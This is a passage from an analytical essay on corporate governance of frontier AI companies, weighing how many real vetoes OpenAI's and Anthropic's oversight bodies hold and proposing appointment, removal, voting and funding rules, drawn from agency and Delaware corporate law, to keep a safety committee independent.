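The *Frontier Governance Framework*, the separate document for the company's legal duties that OpenAI published in May 2026, provides a further alternative. The company's lawyers run the update process. The committee and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee material updates, and the company must publish its reasons for them within 30 days. Not For Private Gain calls this document a watered-down version of the older one. For example, it leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical level. Only the newer document exposes OpenAI to penalties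 under the California law if the company breaks it.

### Counting the vetoes

The foundation and company boards score 8 or 9 out of 10 on the scoring sheet for likeness, so they are one veto player. They get the maximum for appointers, shared members and culture, 1 point for information, and 1 or 2 for money.

The committee is more separate from the chief executive, with a score of 3 to 6:

- **Appointers:** 2 points. The foundation's board chooses the committee, and it also chooses the directors who hire the chief executive.
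- **Shared members:** 0 points.
- **Money:** 0 to 2 points. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy on conflicts of interest. The foundation's own stake was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the committee towards speed.
- **Information:** 1 point. The committee can ask for data but apparently has no staff of its own.
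- **Culture:** 0 or 1 point. Christiano disagrees with the industry in public, but he used to work for OpenAI.

Because the committee has delayed releases that management wanted, it counts as separate on releases even at the upper end of this range.

| Decision | Whose consent it needs | Vetoes on paper | Likely real vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Chief executive and, if it has an approval right, the committee | 1 or 2 | 2, perhaps 1 |
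| Training or testing an unreleased model | Chief executive, perhaps the committee | 1 or 2 | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Changing the *Preparedness Framework* | Chief executive, perhaps the committee | 1 or 2 | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Changing the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Management | 1 | 1 |
| Changing the company's governance guidelines | Company board and foundation board | 2 | 1 |

The figure for releases would fall to 1 if the two formal delays were routine, or if the committee can only halt releases and often hears of problems too late. The contract would settle most of the uncertainty in the second and third rows. With the illustrative error rate of 40% used earlier, a score of 3 to 6 means the committee would stop between 18% and 54% of the harmful releases that the chief executive had approved by mistake. It would stop almost no harmful releases whose dangers the company had missed.

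The next table sets these results beside Anthropic's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Real vetoes on an ordinary release | 2, perhaps 1 | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Real vetoes on a release that relies heavily on competitors' risk | 2, perhaps 1 | 2, but between 1 and 3 |
| Real vetoes on a change to the safety framework | 1, perhaps 2 | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Members of the controlling body who are also company directors | 9 of 11 | 0 of 4 |
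| Known delays or refusals by the extra body | 2 formal requests for delay | None known |
| Outsiders who can enforce the arrangement | Two attorneys general | Some large shareholders |

Anthropic's trust is much more clearly a separate body than OpenAI's committee, which includes company directors, but the trust can veto few decisions. OpenAI's committee reviews every major release and has made management wait. It therefore seems to provide the better second opinion on an ordinary release, though someone comparing only the two bodies' members would expect the opposite.

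OpenAI's arrangement also has stronger outside support. California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over the memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's power to appoint directors and the committee's contract would both survive a stock market listing.

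## Choosing members so that the bodies differ and stay different

Paul Christiano may have made OpenAI's safety committee stricter, but the directors who chose him will also choose his successor, and no known rule requires them to pick another critic. Anyone drafting the rules for an approving body therefore has to think about each member's successors as well as the first members.

### Who nominates

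Whoever draws up a list of candidates can have more influence than whoever picks from it. Suppose a company and an outside group together choose a member of a safety committee. If the company offers two candidates whose ideal points on the strictness scale are 50 and 55, the outside group can't get anyone stricter than 55. If the outside group draws up the list instead and offers candidates at 76 and 80, the company can't get anyone more permissive than 76.

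Taking nominations away from management makes members less likely to come from the CEO's circle. But outsiders know less about the work and may propose people who can't follow a technical report. Management can also get around the rule by talking candidates out of standing, or by donating to the organisation that nominates them.

A drafter might instead leave nominations with the company and reserve some seats for a particular kind of person. More than half of the American federal agencies led by several members do this through party-balance rules, which generally let one party hold no more than a bare majority of the seats, such as three out of five. Sceptics thought presidents could easily evade these rules by appointing members of the other party who agreed with them. A 1976 report for a Senate committee complained that presidents had not chosen "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the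 other party.

Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested the complaint on appointees to 23 agencies under six presidents, from 1979 to 2014. They found political donation records for 578 appointees, 80% of the total. They used these records to place each appointee on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative), where people who give to similar candidates have similar scores.

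| President | Average for appointees from the president's party | Average for appointees from the other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

The same kind of rule made a modest difference under Carter and a large one under Obama. Feinstein and Hemel attribute the change to the parties, since a Republican president in the 1970s could still find a qualified Democrat who was fairly conservative, but such people later became rare. Pressure from the Senate doesn't seem to explain it, because the gap was no larger when the president's opponents controlled the Senate. Appointees also don't seem to have disguised their views by donating to the right candidates before they took office, at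 least at the Federal Communications Commission, where Feinstein and Hemel found that members' donations followed much the same pattern before and after appointment.

The study measures what the members believed, not whether the agencies made better decisions. It cites unpublished work by Daniel Ho, who found that a communications commissioner's party strongly predicted his or her votes, even after controlling for the appointing president's party.

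A reserved seat therefore works only if its label predicts what the holder thinks. "AI safety expert" is a weak predictor, as "Democrat" was in 1979 compared with 2014. Experts disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable, so a company can probably find one who shares its view. The seat would do more to keep the bodies different if an organisation with a cautious record nominated the expert.

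### Who appoints and reappoints

Delaware's courts have tried requiring consent from two groups that owe their positions to different people in companies with a controlling shareholder. When such a company does a deal with its controller, the controller is on both sides, and a court may make the defendants prove that the price and the process were fair, which usually means a long and expensive lawsuit.

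*Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2026) summarises a 2014 decision, known as MFW, that gave controllers who were buying out the other shareholders a way to avoid this. The court would defer to the company if the controller made the deal depend on approval by both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the shareholders other than the controller. The committee had to be free to choose its own advisers and to reject the deal for good, and it had to negotiate the price with care. The other shareholders had to be well informed and free from coercion.

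The controller elects the directors who sit on the committee and can replace them, but it can't replace the minority shareholders. It therefore has much less influence over whether their approval differs from the committee's.

In 2024 the court extended the double approval to other deals that give a controller a special benefit. Delaware's legislature reversed this in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which also introduced the presumption that listed companies' directors are independent. One of the two approvals is now enough unless the deal takes the company private. If the controller opts for committee approval, the committee can consist of just two directors whom the board considers disinterested.

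A shareholder of the energy company Clearway challenged Delaware's SB 21 after the company paid its majority shareholder $117 million for an asset related to a wind project, without a vote by the minority shareholders. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the law did not violate the state's constitution. Two law professors had argued that the law's wording left much of the older case law intact. *SB 21’s § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) called that claim "jaw-dropping". But the court said the legislature had "displaced" the court's own 2024 decision.

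Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, object that the law is inconsistent. Only a buyout still needs the second approval, yet directors who depend on the controller for their seats have at least as much reason to favour it in an ordinary deal. Pacces (2026), in *What Europe Can Learn from the Law & Economics of Delaware SB 21*, is less worried, because courts can still act against controllers who follow the new procedures opportunistically. But the first ruling on the presumption of independence, in June 2026, suggests that shareholders will find it hard to show that a particular director is too close to the controller.

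Copying MFW exactly would do little for a safety framework. Minority shareholders are independent of the founders, but they also profit from a release, so they may well be more permissive than the existing bodies. The second group has to be people who would suffer if the framework were wrongly loosened, or an organisation that acts for them.

Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, propose a way to give such a group a say without a vote on every deal. Public investors would help choose at least two directors, but fewer than a majority. These directors would have a decisive role only when the interests of the controller and the investors conflict. The proposal separates first appointment, renewal and removal, because different people can control each of them. Several places have already tried some combination:

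| Rules | First appointment | Renewal | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual American practice | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| United Kingdom, 2014 rules | Both must agree | Both must agree | Controller |
| Israel | Both must agree | Investors can insist | Both must agree |
| American Stock Exchange, from 1976 to the mid-1980s | Investors | Investors | Investors |

Under the British rules, if the investors rejected a candidate, the company could hold another vote 90 to 120 days later, decided by an ordinary majority of all shareholders. The investors could delay an appointment but not prevent it, so by Tsebelis's method they had no veto.

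Bebchuk and Hamdani think investors should ideally control all three decisions, but they offer a compromise that resembles the Israeli rules. Under it, the controller can block an unsuitable candidate at the start, but the investors alone decide on renewal, so the director has no reason to please the controller once appointed.

The weak point is that investors may not bother to vote. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite research that found that institutional investors in Israel did not vote on directors even when they could have blocked the controller's candidate. A small organisation responsible for filling a few seats would probably take more interest than thousands of shareholders.

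An AI company could give the investors' role to a national academy of sciences or a group of universities, as long as they don't depend on the company's donations. A government agency would have more authority, but its choices might change after each election.

### Who may not sit on two bodies

A ban on shared members stops one group from supplying the deciding votes in both bodies, as the directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards can. But the bodies also lose the benefit of having members who know what each has discussed. Non-voting observers, such as Zico Kolter on OpenAI's company board, preserve most of that benefit.

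A company can comply with such a ban and still choose somebody who left the other body a month earlier. A waiting period of a few years would prevent that, but the company could still choose a director's close friend or business partner. Candidates should therefore also have to disclose such ties to whoever appoints them.

### How long members serve

Short renewable terms give whoever renews them a regular chance to drop a dissenter. Members who serve a single long term don't have to worry about renewal, but a poor member stays for years and a good one leaves just when she knows the job well.

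Bebchuk and Hamdani point out that the value of a term limit depends on who decides on renewal. If the controller decides, a limit reduces how often it can reward a loyal director with another term. If investors alone elect the director, a limit may only force out a director who serves them well. Under the Israeli compromise, a limit protects the controller from having to keep a director indefinitely after accepting them once. Israel therefore allows three terms of three years.

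Staggering the terms also helps. If a committee has five members with five-year terms, and one term ends each year, replacing a majority takes three rounds of appointments unless somebody leaves early.

A member who can't be reappointed may still hope for a job, a consulting contract or a grant from the company. A ban on such benefits for several years after the term ends would cover the obvious cases, though it would discourage some candidates.

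### Grounds for removal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, shows how much a balanced membership depends on the rules for removal. It typically has three members from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The law allowed a president to dismiss members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The ABA Journal reported that in March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause. The firings did not break the party-balance rule, which limits how many seats one party can hold but does not require anyone to fill the others.

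Slaughter sued and won in two lower courts, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, that the FTC exercises that power when it makes rules and brings cases, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss its members at will. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, and members of dozens of similar agencies have probably lost their protection too. The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the majority had unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

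On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow. The administration had fired a governor for a stated cause without letting her argue her case.

Feinstein and Hemel's data end in 2014, when minority members were still legally protected from being fired at will. A president who can fire them at will may still appoint genuine opponents, but the commission stays balanced only as long as the president tolerates it.

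The constitutional argument concerns the president, so a company can still protect the members of a committee or trust. It could allow removal only for misconduct, incapacity or long absence, and give the member written reasons and a hearing. Vague grounds are risky. Feinstein and Hemel note that neither Congress nor the courts had defined the removal grounds listed in the FTC's law, so a determined president might have found a cause if he had needed one.

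Who can remove a member matters even more. Under Delaware law, if one class of shares elects a director, only the holders of that class can remove the director without cause. A committee could follow a similar rule, so that only the organisation that nominated a member could remove that person. Management may then have to work for years with someone it considers incompetent.

Formal protection doesn't stop people from pushing members out. At the food company Dole, two outside directors opposed an offer by the controlling shareholder, who then, with a senior executive's help, forced one of them to resign. Most of OpenAI's directors also left under pressure in November 2023. A company gains much less by forcing a member out if the outside organisation that chose the member also chooses the replacement.

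### Filling vacancies

An empty seat can change a decision as much as a new member can. A rule on vacancies should set a deadline for filling the seat and specify who fills it if the usual appointer misses the deadline. The departing member could also stay until a successor arrives, although an appointer who is happy with that member then has a reason to delay.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could stop agencies from acting when too few members are present. This would give some influence to the Senate, which could leave seats empty by refusing to confirm nominees. At an AI company, such a rule would give management a reason to fill the seats on a committee whose approval it needs to loosen the rules, but to leave seats empty on a committee that can only halt a release.

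### Budget, staff and lawyers

A committee with its own staff is less likely to repeat the mistakes in management's briefing. MFW required the committee to be free to choose its own advisers because directors who rely on the controller's lawyers and bankers hear mostly the controller's side. A safety committee needs its own technical expert for the same reason. It also needs its own lawyer, since the company's lawyers represent the company and may have drafted the proposal.

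The company should pay the budget several years in advance or into a separate fund, so that management can't reduce it after a refusal. Some of the money will be spent repeating work the company has already done. Managers may also be less frank with people who bring their own lawyer.

Management can still keep a well-funded committee ignorant by sending documents late or by refusing its experts access to an unreleased model. The committee therefore also needs a right to documents, staff and models, and its time to decide should not start until it has them.

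### The number of votes

Members who differ from the majority add a veto only if the body can't act without them. On a commission with three Republicans and two Democrats, the Republicans can pass anything all three agree on. The large gaps that Feinstein and Hemel found gave the minority a voice, and perhaps a way to alert Congress, but no veto.

The Congressional Research Service notes that a supermajority rule would change this. If a five-member commission needed four votes, at least one of them would have to come from outside the largest party. In general, if one appointer chooses at most m members of a body, requiring m + 1 votes means that nothing can pass without the vote of a member that appointer did not choose.

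The rule should specify a number of votes, not a share of the members present. Suppose a president fires the two minority members of a five-member commission and leaves their seats empty. The remaining three can't decide anything if decisions need four votes, but they can pass anything they all agree on if decisions need four fifths of those present.

Like any other veto, a high threshold also blocks good changes. Management can evade it by moving decisions elsewhere, for instance by calling a loosening a technical correction. The committee or its chair should therefore decide which proposals count as a loosening.

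### How the differences wear away

Even if nobody breaks a rule, the members may come to think more like management. They meet the executives every month and like some of them, and they hear the company's reasons far more often than anyone else's. Delaware's courts don't treat this as a problem in itself. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a case in which nearly 20 years of service alongside another director did not cast doubt on a director's independence.

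Small changes of view add up, because each point a body moves lowers the minimum it will accept by two. If a body at 78 becomes one point more permissive each year, after five years it will accept anything down to 66 instead of 76.

No single event proves that a body is losing its independence, and most of the signs have an innocent explanation too.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
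|---|---|---|
| A member leaves soon after opposing management | Illness or a better job | What the member tells the nominating organisation in private |
| A seat stays empty for months | Few people are qualified | When the search began, and who rejected the candidates |
| More members receive money from the company or its founders | The field is small | This year's disclosures against last year's |
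| Papers arrive later and are shorter | The company is releasing models more often | The dates, and what the full reports contained |
| Fewer proposals reach the body | Management has dropped its weaker ideas | Similar decisions that the company made by another route |

Someone other than the company or the body itself should review these signs every year. The organisation that nominates the members is a natural choice, because it can act on the result when it next fills a seat. It could update the scoring sheet for likeness, interview every member who left, and publish how many proposals each body approved, changed or refused.

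The reviewer could also give every member of the board and the committee the same five or six invented proposals and ask them each to write down a decision before discussing them with anyone. If the two groups gave different answers a few years ago and now always agree, they have probably grown alike. Members know that nothing depends on their answers, so they may be stricter on paper than in a real decision, but the comparison over time would still be useful. The reviewer should not show individual answers to management, which could use them to work out the least it has to concede.

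### The case against choosing for difference

A ban on all ties to AI companies would exclude many people who know the subject, and might leave a committee that is independent but easy to mislead. The drafter can instead be strict about current ties to the company itself and more relaxed about past ties to it or ties to its rivals, and the committee can hire the expertise it lacks.

Another objection is that members with different appointers may distrust each other, so that executives tell them less and meetings turn into negotiations. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that people have made this objection to nearly every outside check on boards, including independent directors. They add that harmony is not obviously desirable when interests conflict. Their reply is convincing for a vote on whether to loosen a policy but weaker for the company's everyday business, so the special members should have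 no more power over everyday business than other members do.

Deadlock is a more serious risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that supermajority and quorum rules could impair an agency's ability to act quickly, "or at all". The history of second chambers suggests that an approving body that refuses everything may also not last. Both risks are smaller if only the most dangerous kinds of loosening need the extra approval.

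An outside organisation might also choose someone who wants the company to fail. Such a person would refuse every loosening, including corrections that make the framework more accurate. Letting the company reject candidates helps, but with unlimited rejections it could wait for a permissive one. Two rejections for each seat would be a reasonable compromise. A voting rule that lets a proposal pass despite one member's objection gives further protection.

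There is also little evidence that a more varied body makes better decisions, and Feinstein and Hemel are careful not to claim that it does. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite studies from Korea, India and elsewhere suggesting that even ordinary independent directors can raise the value of companies with a controlling shareholder. A company that finds these rules too burdensome may therefore still benefit from its existing bodies, but it should not describe them as separate vetoes.

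### Moving one body to 78

In the original example, with the framework at 80 and the safety committee at 60, management could lower the framework to just above 40.

Suppose the company leaves the board and the trust alone and gives the committee five new members. An outside scientific organisation nominates them, and their ideal points turn out to be 60, 66, 72, 78 and 84. The result depends on how many of them must agree:

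| Votes required to loosen | Ideal point of the deciding member | Lowest policy the committee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 72 | 64 |
| 4 of 5 | 78 | 76 |
| 5 of 5 | 84 | None below 80 |

With four votes required, the committee behaves like one person at 78, and management gets just above 76 instead of just above 40. The member at 84 can't block a proposal alone. The four-vote rule also gives management a reason to fill empty seats quickly, because if the member at 60 leaves, all four remaining members must agree, and the one at 84 will refuse any loosening.

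Suppose that the outside organisation chooses only the first five members, and management fills each seat as it becomes free. Management picks people at 55, and the strictest member happens to leave first each time. The committee accepts policies down to 64 after one replacement, down to 52 after two, and down to 40 after three, which is where the example began. If one term ends each year, this could take as little as three years.

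The rule that puts the committee at 78 and keeps it there therefore applies to every appointment, not just the first. **An outside organisation that the company neither funds nor controls fills every seat on the committee, including those vacated early, and only that organisation can renew or remove a member.** The company may reject two candidates for a seat, but it has no say after that.

No rule can guarantee the exact number. The organisation has to look for people who would accept a small, well-supported loosening and refuse a large one, and it will sometimes misjudge them. It could also become more permissive, so the yearly review should cover its funding and leadership. The company should put the rule in its charter or in a contract with the organisation, and require the committee's consent to any change. If the rule is only in the safety framework, and the board can amend the framework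 alone, the board could take the seats back as soon as the committee refuses approval.
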